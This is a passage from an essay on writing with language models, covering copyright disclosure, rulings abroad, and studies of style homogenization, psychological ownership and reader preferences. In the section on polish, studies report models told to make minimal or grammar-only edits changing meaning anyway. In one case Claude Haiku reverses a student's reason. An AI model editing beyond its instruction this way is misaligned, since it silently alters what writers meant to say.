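### A novel with ten written chapters and five drafted ones

Suppose a novelist writes chapters 1 to 10 herself and has a model line-edit them. She has the model draft chapters 11 to 15 from her outline, then revises them. The Copyright Office's guidance requires her to disclose any generated material that is more than trivial and to describe briefly what she contributed.

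If the line edit only corrected spelling and punctuation, she has nothing to disclose about the first ten chapters, but if the model recast whole paragraphs, she should disclose that. For the last five chapters, she should exclude the generated text and claim her revisions. She can also claim the selection and arrangement of all the text in the book. She lists herself as the author and doesn't name the model as a co-author.

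| Part of the novel | What she owns | What a rival could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters 1–10, her sentences with small corrections | The wording and the detailed plot | Only the general ideas |
| Chapters 1–10, sentences the model recast | Whatever remains of her wording, and her plot | New phrasing that came from the model |
| Chapters 11–15, sentences she wrote or reworked | Her wording | Only the general ideas |
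| Chapters 11–15, sentences she left alone | Their place in her arrangement | The sentences, taken individually |

Suppose chapter 12 has 300 sentences and she has substantially rewritten 120. A rival could copy a description of a harbor from the other 180. Copying the chapter in order would be riskier, because he might then copy her arrangement and the events she had planned. He also couldn't freely reuse a distinctive character she had developed in the first ten chapters. And he can't tell from the printed book which 180 sentences are the model's, so any sentence he copied might be hers. In court, her drafts and chat records would help her show which words were hers.

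Someone who pirated the whole novel would still infringe her copyright, since ten chapters are plainly hers. A writer who generated all fifteen chapters from a premise and changed a few phrases could sue a pirate only over her edits and perhaps her arrangement, which should worry anyone who publishes many books that way.

Hiding the model's part is risky too. The Office can cancel a registration, as it did with *Zarya*, and a court can disregard one if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. Since 2023 the Office has registered hundreds of works that contain AI-generated material, so an honest application can still succeed.

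Marche's statement that he was "legally" the author of *Death of an Author* also looks too simple under these rules. He could claim copyright in the book's arrangement and in any sentences he changed himself, but not in the prose ChatGPT wrote on his instructions or the changes he told Sudowrite to make. He might own parts of the plot if his notes were detailed enough and the book followed them.

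### Britain and China

A rule in a 1988 British statute seems to favor people who prompt a model. It gives fifty years of protection to a work that a computer generates without a human author, and it treats as the author whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation. That might be the novelist who typed the premise or the company that built the model. The U.S. Copyright Office found in January 2025 that it was still unclear how the rule applied to generative AI. The British government kept the rule after a consultation that began in 2021 and opened another consultation in December 2024.

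The Beijing Internet Court gave prompts much more weight in November 2023. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger named Liu used it without permission. The court held that Li was the author because his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual effort and taste. The American Office would have disregarded the effort and treated most of the choices as ideas. But the Beijing ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and one in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, partly because the designer couldn't document how she had shaped the pictures.

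Japan's official guidelines, published in 2024, fall between the American and Beijing approaches. They focus on the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the selection among results and any later human changes. Under all these systems, a writer strengthens her claim to authorship by revising the text herself and keeping a record of her revisions.

### How far legal authorship matches creative authorship

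Copyright law sometimes treats someone who made no creative choices as an author. When an employee writes a brochure as part of her job, American law treats the company as its author. The law also requires so little creativity that a dull email about parking can qualify. A registration certificate therefore can't prove that a novelist is the creative author of her book. Shupe's registration covers only an arrangement, but that doesn't show that she is a lesser artist.

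The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. Copyright leaves a mystery's central twist unprotected so that other writers can use it, regardless of how inventive the person who thought of it was.

Even so, the Copyright Office had to examine whether directing a model amounts to controlling its words, a question that also divides writers. For text that a writer accepts unchanged, its answer is close to Ted Chiang's. For text she reworks, its method is closer to the view that authorship depends on how the work is divided, since it gives her copyright in the sentences she changed and leaves the rest unowned. Anyone convinced by its reasoning about dice and commissions has grounds to doubt that prompting alone makes a person the creative author of prose, and those grounds would hold even if Congress gave prompters full copyright.

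## Whether the model changes what writers say and how they sound

A writer can own the copyright in every sentence she reworked and still find that the chapter makes a point she didn't intend or sounds like everyone else's. That possibility is a problem for the view that a language model is a tool like a pen, because a pen doesn't affect an essay's conclusion. If a model regularly changes writers' conclusions, or gives different writers the same voice, it is more like a collaborator than a tool.

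A defender can answer that photographic equipment also has tendencies, such as the way a wide-angle lens stretches faces near the edge of the frame. But a photographer knows what the lens does and can use the effect or avoid it. A writer can do the same with a model's changes only if she notices them.

### When writers ask only for polish

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models' instructions ranged from a general revision to minimal or grammar-only edits.

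To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used a program that turns each essay into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that essays with similar content get similar numbers. The students' own revisions changed these numbers slightly and in varied ways. The models' revisions changed them more, and mostly in the same way, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models also cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%, while students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

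One student wrote that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, changed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. It dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, which no longer supported the conclusion.

The experts' comments may have led the models to change more than grammar, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without comments. It also matters that the students were revising their own work. They knew what they had meant, and some may not have wanted to do much more to it.

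*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) describes a similar difference in how people and models edit arguments to make them more suitable for a discussion. Models often scatter edits through the text and noticeably change its meaning, while people tend to keep related changes together and preserve the meaning.

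Personal stories show the effect on style more clearly. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person accounts, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. The study tracked 13 features of style, such as sentence length and the use of "I". When asked to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to "rewrite" instead of "improve" made almost no difference.

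These rewrites kept the subject matter fairly well. Rewrites and their originals averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 on a similarity scale where random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. But the score can stay high when a "not" moves or a "perhaps" disappears, so it is weak evidence that a story kept its point. Van Nuenen also found that the rewritten narrators explained less with words like "because" and looked back more with phrases like "I now realize". In a memoir, these edits change how the writer understands what happened to her.

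### How much of a writer's voice survives

People who study disputed authorship can often identify a writer from small habits, such as punctuation or a preference for certain common words. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested whether those habits remain after a language model rewrites the text. A program they trained on posts by 50 bloggers correctly identified the author of a new post 81.5% of the time. After a small open model rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism, the program was right 15% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Accuracy fell nearly as much after rewrites by GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model.

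In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every one of them, but with rewritten posts the success rate leveled off at about half as more posts were combined.

When the small model fixed only grammar and spelling, a simpler identification program lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 38.5 after a full rewrite. This result is more reassuring about proofreading than the essays on self-driving cars are, but the two studies measured different things. A writer can remain recognizable in a sentence that now says the opposite of what she meant. A novelist who uses a model to proofread probably keeps her voice, but she still has to read the changes to check that they preserve her meaning.

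Malik and Awan didn't test human readers, so a writer's friends might still recognize her after a rewrite even when a program can't. News stories were an exception, because the more sophisticated program could still identify reporters after a rewrite. It presumably relied on what they wrote about, since the reporters in the sample stuck to their own topics.

### Suggestions that arrive while the writer is typing

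A model can also influence a text before there is a draft to edit. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

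The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a small to moderate increase of 0.44 standard deviations. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward the Americans' unassisted style more than they moved American writing toward the Indians' style. A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6% of the essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%.

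Better grammar doesn't account for this, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. One Indian participant writing unaided about Diwali, for example, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, still mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the description with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". When Indian participants began to write about a public figure, the first name the program suggested was never the one they chose.

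An assistant can shift opinions as well as descriptions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, according to 500 independent judges, and also the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. The study doesn't show that ordinary assistants have a comparable slant, or that the change lasts.

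A newer experiment also suggests that using a model changes what people write. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without the model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and people with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write. The comparison also covers only what the essays argued, so it can't confirm that using a model changes what people believe.

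### Why models push writers the same way

Because a model favors likely continuations, it tends to replace unusual phrases with more expected ones when it rewrites a passage. Van Nuenen found that the rewritten stories used a more varied vocabulary than the originals, but their words were easier for another language model to predict. The models had replaced repeated plain words with a range of synonyms typical of polished prose. Raising the temperature setting barely changed the pattern.

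Training on people's rankings of responses probably narrows the range further, because it rewards prose that most raters like without accounting for a particular novelist's fondness for long, unpunctuated sentences. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this is why the models made essays both more emotional and more analytical, since each quality may appeal to some raters, but their experiment didn't test this. Their explanation fits the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that a model trained to follow instructions has fewer effective options for each next word.

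Writers also have to accept a model's suggestions, but they can reject most of them, feel quite selective, and still end up with an essay that is about half model text. In the experiment with Indian and American participants, people rejected almost seven of every eight suggestions, yet model text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. Participants accepted 9% of suggestions in the first third of a piece and 16% in the last.

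### Drafting compared with editing

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, separated the stages of writing by passing stories along a chain. One contributor planned a story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains had only people, others had only GPT-4 Turbo, and in the rest people did one job and the model did the others. The study used 427 story versions, which 333 people helped write.

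Readers rated the all-model stories as more creative than the all-human ones, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35. But all-model stories written from the same prompt were much more alike, scoring 0.19 for variety compared with 0.53 for the human stories. For example, two separate all-model chains both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

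| The job people did | Variety among the finished stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft from the model's plan | 0.28 |
| Commenting on the model's drafts | 0.21 |
| Revising the model's drafts | 0.40 |

A writer who gives a model her own outline therefore keeps more of what makes her story distinctive than a writer who puts the model's plot into her own words. This supports writers like Coral Hart who say that their outlines matter. It also suggests that a writer who takes her plot from a model, as Jayani did in the imaginary case, may not make up for that loss by writing every sentence herself. Commenting on drafts added almost nothing, apparently because the model used little of the advice.

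GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and each job went to a different stranger. A novelist who plans, drafts and revises her own book has more chances to bring it closer to what she wanted.

A writer who edits a model's draft may not fully restore her own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people edited model drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they were happy with the style. Their edits were often sensible, as when one person replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style by about half a standard deviation, but the results were still much closer to the model's style. They were also closer to other participants' edited texts than to anything the same person had written alone. The participants didn't notice, and rated their edited and unassisted texts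 as equally typical of them. The measurement may exaggerate the gap, because the unassisted texts were for different occasions and people's style varies with the occasion.

Even a thorough line edit can leave a model's narrative choices unchanged. *StoryScope* (2026) describes a program that detects AI fiction from such choices, including stating the theme outright or having each event lead neatly to the next. When the researchers had Gemini remove clichés and purple prose from 278 of its own stories, the detector's score fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 93.9%. A human editor might have changed more, but would have had to rethink the scenes as well as the sentences.

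Models that draft without an outline can also reuse the same plots. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that popular Chinese models continued novels in very similar ways, often with a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. The risk is greatest for a writer who starts with a short premise and edits lightly, because she contributes the least of her own material.

### One story and literature as a whole

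Each author may reasonably use a model to improve a story, but readers may lose if the model improves a thousand stories in the same way. The best-known evidence for this is a 2024 experiment in which Doshi and Hauser gave some short-story writers an idea from a language model. Raters judged the stories with model ideas more creative than the others, but those stories also resembled one another more.

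Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalyzed the 293 stories. By the original measure, similarity rose by 0.56 standard deviations for writers who saw one idea. With three other embedding programs, Liu and Shu got increases between 0.29 and 0.50. One common statistical correction reversed the result, making the assisted stories appear more varied. They argue convincingly that the correction was at fault, because it subtracts the average of all the stories and then rescales what is left. The rescaling magnifies tiny differences among stories close to the average, as the assisted ones were. When they used a method without the rescaling, they found the original effect again. The assisted stories were also 10 to 17% longer. In the one test they report that accounts for length, the effect fell to 0.21, which could be due to chance.

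Newer models have a similar effect, though it can be very small. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write short essays alone, with one assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both. The assistants mostly gave brief feedback. Working with one assistant raised the quality of the essays by a third of a point on a five-point scale. It also raised the similarity of their ideas from 0.735 to 0.748, a small but statistically detectable increase.

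In all these experiments, many people answered the same few prompts. Novelists choose their own subjects, so the results may overstate how far models make novels alike. Studies of writing outside the laboratory have other problems. Liu and Shu found that answers on two technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, seemed to become much more alike after ChatGPT appeared. But the answers had also become longer, and the similarity measure the researchers were testing rises with length. When they replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, the apparent convergence was just as large.

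Research abstracts better show the gap between what a model can do and what has happened so far. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of scientists' native languages in their English. Those traces were weaker in abstracts written after language models arrived, but they weakened more when a model rewrote every abstract. The researchers treat their experiment as an upper limit, because many scientists don't use models and others use them for only part of the text. The same is presumably true of novelists.

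### What reduces the effect

The common advice to write first and consult the model afterwards seems sound if consulting means asking questions or reading comments. In the essay experiment about money, 28 people used the model only lightly, often for information or criticism, and their essays were about as varied as those by people who had no model. They chose to work that way, so their light use may not fully explain the result. But writing first does little to preserve variety if the model then revises the draft. In the story chains, drafts that people had written became more alike as the model reworked them.

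Asking the model to preserve the author's voice helps somewhat. In van Nuenen's test, it reduced the average change in style by 32%. Contractions mostly survived, but the models still replaced plain words. The request helped the bloggers even less, and their identities remained hard to recover.

Changing how the model delivers its edits may work better. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained a model to suggest self-contained changes to single sentences, which the author can accept or reject one at a time. After several rounds, the arguments were nearly as appropriate in tone as after a full rewrite. A student would have been much more likely to notice "drawbacks" and "benefits" changing places if the swap had been a single suggestion.

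Using more than one model might also help if each does a different job. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, people with two assistants had ideas about as varied as those of people working alone. For creative pieces, one assistant helped with imagination and the other with structure. The difference between having one assistant and two could be due to chance, and some participants found two distracting. Switching from one company's model to another's is less promising, because all three models that rewrote personal stories changed them in the same direction.

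### Whether human editors do the same

Defenders of AI can reply that writers have always faced such pressures. Much of the bareness of Raymond Carver's prose came from his editor, Gordon Lish. Workshops pass on shared tastes, and romance publishers expect a happy ending. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) contrasts the sameness of AI prose with what creative writing programs teach, but graduates may not write the way they were taught.

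The story chains offer some support for this reply. Variety fell by 0.11 when people revised other people's stories and by 0.08 when the model revised people's drafts. The human drafts had more variety to lose, and some revisers were bringing an off-topic story back to the prompt. After two rounds, the all-human stories were still more varied than those from any chain that included the model.

Language models could make books more alike than human editors do, even if they change each book less. Gordon Lish had an enormous influence on Raymond Carver as his editor, but most American writers of the time had other editors with different tastes. Now millions of people use a handful of models with similar tendencies.

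A fair test would give the same unpublished stories, by many writers, to a varied group of professional editors and to several models, with the same brief. It would also have to match the amount of editing, because an editor who changes one word in twenty will preserve more of a writer's voice than a model that changes half. Malik and Awan list such a comparison as future work. The writers could then mark every change of meaning without knowing whether an editor or a model had made it, and researchers could measure how recognizable each writer remained and how alike the stories had become. If the editors' versions converged as much as the models' did, the complaint about sameness would apply to editing in general.

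## Whether writers feel that the text is theirs

The people who edited a model's drafts of their wedding vows didn't notice how much of the model's style remained, so writers can be mistaken about how much of a text is theirs. Their feeling that a text is theirs still matters, because writers often appeal to it when they argue about authorship, and because it tends to come from some of the same things that make a person an author.

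According to a theory of psychological ownership by Jon Pierce and colleagues, people come to feel that something is theirs in three main ways. They put work into it, get to know it intimately, or feel in control of it. A novelist who has spent three years on a book has usually done all three. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) applies this theory to writing with AI.

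Work and control are also reasons for calling someone an author, so the feeling that a text is one's own is some evidence of creative authorship. But it can't settle who the author is, because a copyeditor may become possessive about a manuscript after months of work on it, and a ghostwriter may feel nothing for a memoir even though she chose every word.

Researchers usually measure psychological ownership with a short questionnaire. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?", with answers from 1 (no ownership) to 7 (full ownership). They also asked how responsible people felt for the text, how personally connected they felt to its content, and how emotionally connected they felt to it, then averaged the four answers. People tend to answer all four alike, which is the usual reason for averaging them, but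 a writer could feel fully responsible for a dull report and have no emotional connection to it.

### The ghostwriter effect and the length of the prompt

People don't always credit a model for text it wrote, even when they don't feel that the text is theirs. Draxler and colleagues named this "The AI Ghostwriter Effect" in a 2024 paper. They had people write postcards themselves, or edit or choose postcards that an AI had written, and then sign them. People felt little ownership of the AI's postcards but still didn't list the AI as an author. Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) note in *AnchoredAI* that people in a follow-up were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI. So a person who doesn't feel like the author may still leave a model off the title page because she thinks that programs don't get credits.

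*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) tested whether people feel more ownership of a text when they write longer prompts. Each of 31 participants produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about assigned subjects, such as a boy, a boat and a cat. They wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the other three from prompts of different lengths.

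| What the person wrote | Nearest of the five uses | Average ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | Drafting from a short premise | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | Drafting from an outline | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | Drafting from a full outline, or rewriting | 4.57 |
| The whole story | None | 6.29 |

The lowest score is unsurprising, since most people who were allowed three words typed only the three nouns, without contributing even a premise. When people could write longer prompts, they added plot. About 40% of the longer prompts contained no instructions and read like partly finished stories.

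In a second experiment, 34 other people wrote even longer prompts, but their sense of ownership stopped rising. It averaged 4.69 for prompts of at least 150 words and 4.54 for prompts of at least 200, compared with 6.19 for stories written alone. They had typed at least as many words as the story contained, but still felt that it was less theirs. The most likely reason is that the model had replaced their wording, though the experiment didn't test this. Participants also couldn't revise the model's story, and a novelist who spends a week reworking a generated chapter might feel very differently about it.

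### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Zhang and colleagues studied help given while a person is writing. They had 176 people write a business email unaided, a project proposal with a program that suggested the next sentence on request, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", a program presented as a style and tone coach. About 30% of the text in the assisted pieces came from the model.

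Writers' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Presenting the program as a coach therefore didn't prevent the loss. But the size of the loss is uncertain, because each kind of help was used for a different kind of document, and people may care less about a proposal for an imaginary product than about an email.

Half the participants had also supplied a sample of their writing. GPT-4o listed five features of the sample's style, which the program then tried to match. These participants rated their ownership 0.43 points higher on average than the others, but that average includes the email, which they wrote without the AI. A simple average of the group scores that Zhang and colleagues report gives a gap of about 0.1 points for the email, 0.3 for the proposal and 0.9 for the cover letter. Matching the writer's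 style seems to have helped most in the cover letter, where writers had to present themselves.

### Comments in the margin and rewrites in a chat window

Lou and colleagues compared two ways of delivering a model's feedback. They gave 22 students eight minutes each to revise sample essays from an American college admissions test, with the time limit applying to each essay. The students used a chat window beside the document for two essays, and for the other two the model attached short comments to particular passages, as a colleague might in Microsoft Word.

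The students used the two systems quite differently. When fixing grammar, word choice and style, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat window and 35 from the comments. They changed 22.5% of the essay with chat and 6.8% with comments. One student described pasting a whole revised essay from the chat window, then reading it over.

Students felt the revision was more theirs when they had done more of it themselves. Their agreement with the statement "I am the main contributor to the content of this revision" averaged 2.3 after chat and 4.0 after comments. Their sense of control was also higher after comments, at 4.1 compared with 3.5 after chat. They found the comments more mentally demanding, rating them 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for chat. Several said they liked having to think about each change.

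Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to the link between each comment and its passage. The length of the responses may matter just as much. A chat reply averaged about 300 words and could contain a complete rewrite, while a comment averaged 29 words. The experiment therefore also compares feedback with rewriting, and people would probably feel more ownership after feedback wherever it appeared on the screen. The students were also revising strangers' essays, so the experiment doesn't show whether a novelist revising her own chapter would lose the feeling that it is hers.

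### How practicing writers decide when to use a model

Guo and colleagues interviewed creative writers who had used AI for months or years. Their decisions about when to use it depended mostly on whether they knew what they wanted and how to say it. If they knew both, they tended to write the passage themselves. If they had an idea but no words for it, they might ask the model for a version, and if they had no clear idea, they used the model to explore. They then kept the result, rewrote it, tried again or took only an idea from it.

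Writers disagreed about what made a text theirs. One self-published novelist felt ownership of a story because they had come up with the premise, even though AI had written the words. Later, to speed up a book in an unfamiliar genre, the novelist had AI create the main plot as well. The feeling of ownership faded, and the novelist decided to use less AI on the next project.

Another writer felt like a director giving instructions to an actor and was happy to keep generated text. The essayist who refused to keep any of ChatGPT's text cared just as much about ownership. A writer of stories and poems came to see the model as a "ghostly co-writer" and felt like an impostor for using it.

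The experience of the fantasy novelist with carpal tunnel syndrome complicates the finding about cover letters. The novelist felt *less* ownership, partly because the AI imitated the novelist's style so well. A job applicant may be pleased to see a sentence she could have written, but a novelist may realize that her style no longer distinguishes her sentences from the AI's.

### What "adding the egg" means

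Carrera and colleagues wanted to know what writers have to add before a text feels like their own. They took their title from a story that a novelist told them about pancake mix in the 1950s. The mix needed only water, and buyers felt that using it was cheating. So the makers told them to add an egg, which the mix didn't need, and that was enough to make the pancakes feel homemade.

Researchers gave nine professional creative writers and nine other people 15 minutes with one of three programs. All three programs added a paragraph of about a hundred words to the end of the writer's text, and they differed only in appearance. One was a chat with a robot, another had menus and sliders, and the third had a single button with a sparkling quill.

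The writers looked for control in three places:

- Explicit control: choosing when the program writes, changing its settings or giving it instructions.
- Implicit control: steering the program through the text that is already on the page. A writer who wants a grim next paragraph makes the last one grim.
- Control of the writing process: keeping one's usual way of working, for example by cutting and editing as one goes. One novelist relies on his subconscious to surprise him, and large blocks of generated text got in the way.

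They also felt that a text was theirs on three grounds: its wording and voice (stylistic ownership), its ideas (conceptual ownership) and the work they had put in (effort-based ownership). The professionals tended to care most about style, and the others about ideas. Effort mattered to one poet, who needed to be able to say "that I sweated it out" and wondered whether this was Calvinism.

Carrera and colleagues suspect that the chat program also made people think more about ideas, because a chat suggests a conversation about the story. Only six people used each program, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the program and how much from the writers' backgrounds.

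Two novelists who have a model draft from their outlines may feel differently about the results, because one cares about plot and the other about sentences. *TombWriter* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes writers who had both reactions at once. Five experienced writers spent three days on stories of their own choosing. They built each scene from "beats", short statements of what happens, such as one character confronting another about missing documents. They could write the beats themselves, edit them or have the model work out what the characters would do. The model then turned the beats into prose.

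All five said the story was theirs, but several said it no longer sounded like them. One felt in control until the prose appeared at the last step, and was reluctant to claim that prose because it was so obviously AI writing. Another claimed the story because it wouldn't exist without the person who had made it. That test is too generous, because it would also make the client who commissions a portrait its author.

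### Ways of working that keep the feeling strong

Small suggestions seem to reduce writers' sense of ownership less than large ones. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which suggested paragraphs reduced it more than suggested sentences did. In another, by Lehmann and colleagues, people felt more ownership when they inserted the suggestions themselves than when the program inserted them automatically. Together with the results for margin comments, these findings favor programs that make the writer decide on one change at a time.

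Whether writers draft before or after consulting a model probably matters too, but none of these experiments compared the two. Many of the writers Guo and colleagues interviewed wouldn't use a model to generate text or ideas until they had made an effort of their own, unless they planned to revise heavily. Pierce's theory suggests that waiting might help because a writer who has finished a draft has already worked on it, knows it well and has controlled its direction, so she would already feel that it is hers when the model changes it.

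Writers' sense of ownership broadly follows the order of the five uses. It is lowest when a model drafts from a premise, and higher when the writer supplies more of the content or does the writing herself. None of these studies tested proofreading alone, which would presumably leave the feeling almost intact. Drafting from an outline is the hardest use to place, because it scored in the middle in the story experiment, but every writer who tried TombWriter claimed the result as their own.

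### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of these studies are small and use short tasks. Someone paid to write 150 words about a boy, a boat and a cat has little reason to care whose story it is. Participants also answered the same ownership questions after each version of a task, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. That may have exaggerated the differences.

Experienced users have more at stake, but those who agree to be interviewed about writing with AI mostly like it enough to continue. Andersson and Elmqvist summarize a seven-month study by Grigis and De Angeli in which professional playwrights maintained that the creative effort was entirely theirs. Most of them still decided that the technology was unsuitable for writing plays, so a strong sense of ownership doesn't mean that a writer is satisfied with the work or the method.

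### Ownership that a writer hasn't earned

The egg in the pancake mix raises a more serious problem, because adding it changed how the cook felt but didn't improve the pancakes. Some features that increase psychological ownership may likewise change how writers feel about a text without improving it.

The fake sliders in Carrera and colleagues' program had no effect on the text. One user noticed that they didn't seem to do much, but others felt more in control because of them. The style-matching program in the cover-letter study did affect the text, and it raised people's sense of ownership even though they accepted about five percentage points more of the model's writing. If ownership depended only on how much of the text a person had written, it should have fallen.

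In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) made short prompts tedious to submit. In one version, people who wrote fewer than 150 words had to move a slider up and down, as many as 225 times for the shortest prompts. The median prompt grew from 15 words to 49, and median ownership rose from 28 to 48 on a 100-point scale. Part of the increase in ownership may be justified, since longer prompts put more of the person's ideas into the story. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone used the ordinary button first.

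But at least 11 of the 29 participants pumped the slider without adding a word to their prompt. The averages don't show how these participants felt, though one participant reported a "slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". Ownership was also more closely related to mental demand than to prompt length. When Joshi and Vogel added AI suggestions for expanding the prompt, a new group wrote about a hundred words more but didn't feel reliably more ownership.

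Writers can also feel less ownership than their work justifies. The writer who felt like an impostor may have done more than enough to be the author, and the people who typed 200 words for a story of the same length supplied most of its content. A writer's feeling is better evidence when she can trace it to something she did to the text. The novelist who had handed over a plot could say exactly what was missing from the book. Someone may feel closer to a story after the effort of pumping a slider, but that effort contributed nothing to the story.

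## Whether readers, publishers and prizes accept AI-assisted books

Someone browsing in a bookshop can judge a novel's prose, but she can't tell whether the novelist rewrote a chapter six times or accepted a model's first draft. She depends on the author and publisher to tell her, and she may like a page and still reject the book when she learns how the author wrote it.

### What readers choose when nobody tells them

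*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares human and AI imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Graduates of leading American creative-writing programs and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which set out the content of an excerpt of up to 450 words. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without labels, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

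Twenty-eight of the readers had creative-writing degrees and had also written the human excerpts, though they never judged their own. The other 516 were general readers with a college education. In a second round, the researchers trained ChatGPT further, or fine-tuned it, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

| Readers | Question | AI chosen after ordinary prompting | AI chosen after fine-tuning |
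|---|---|---|---|
| With creative-writing degrees | Closer to the author's style | 29% (odds ratio 0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| With creative-writing degrees | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and a higher ratio means readers preferred the AI excerpt. The ratios make the preferences look bigger than they are, because each one divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that she picks the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16, for example, means that readers chose the AI excerpt about three times in four. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for fine-tuning, and those for ordinary prompting come from converting the ratios in the same way.

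With ordinary prompting, the trained readers clearly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's, though the trained readers' preference on quality was modest. General readers hardly agreed with one another about which excerpt was better, so the group's preference poorly predicts any one reader's choice.

The trained readers seem to have disliked certain stylistic habits. In the first round, they were less likely to choose an excerpt that scored high on an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, these features accounted for almost none of it.

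A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a novel holds together, and the human writers were imitating someone else, so they couldn't use their own voices. The models are also old now. The bigger limitation for authorship is that every excerpt came entirely from a person or entirely from a model, so the experiment didn't test a book that a novelist had drafted with a model and then revised. Readers can also prefer a text without thinking that the person who commissioned it is its author, just as they may well prefer a footballer's ghostwritten memoir to the one the footballer would have written.

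### What changes when readers know

Most people are bad at recognizing AI text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, reviews six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In another experiment, readers correctly identified the source of poems 46.6% of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. People who use language models every day for their own writing do much better, at least with nonfiction.

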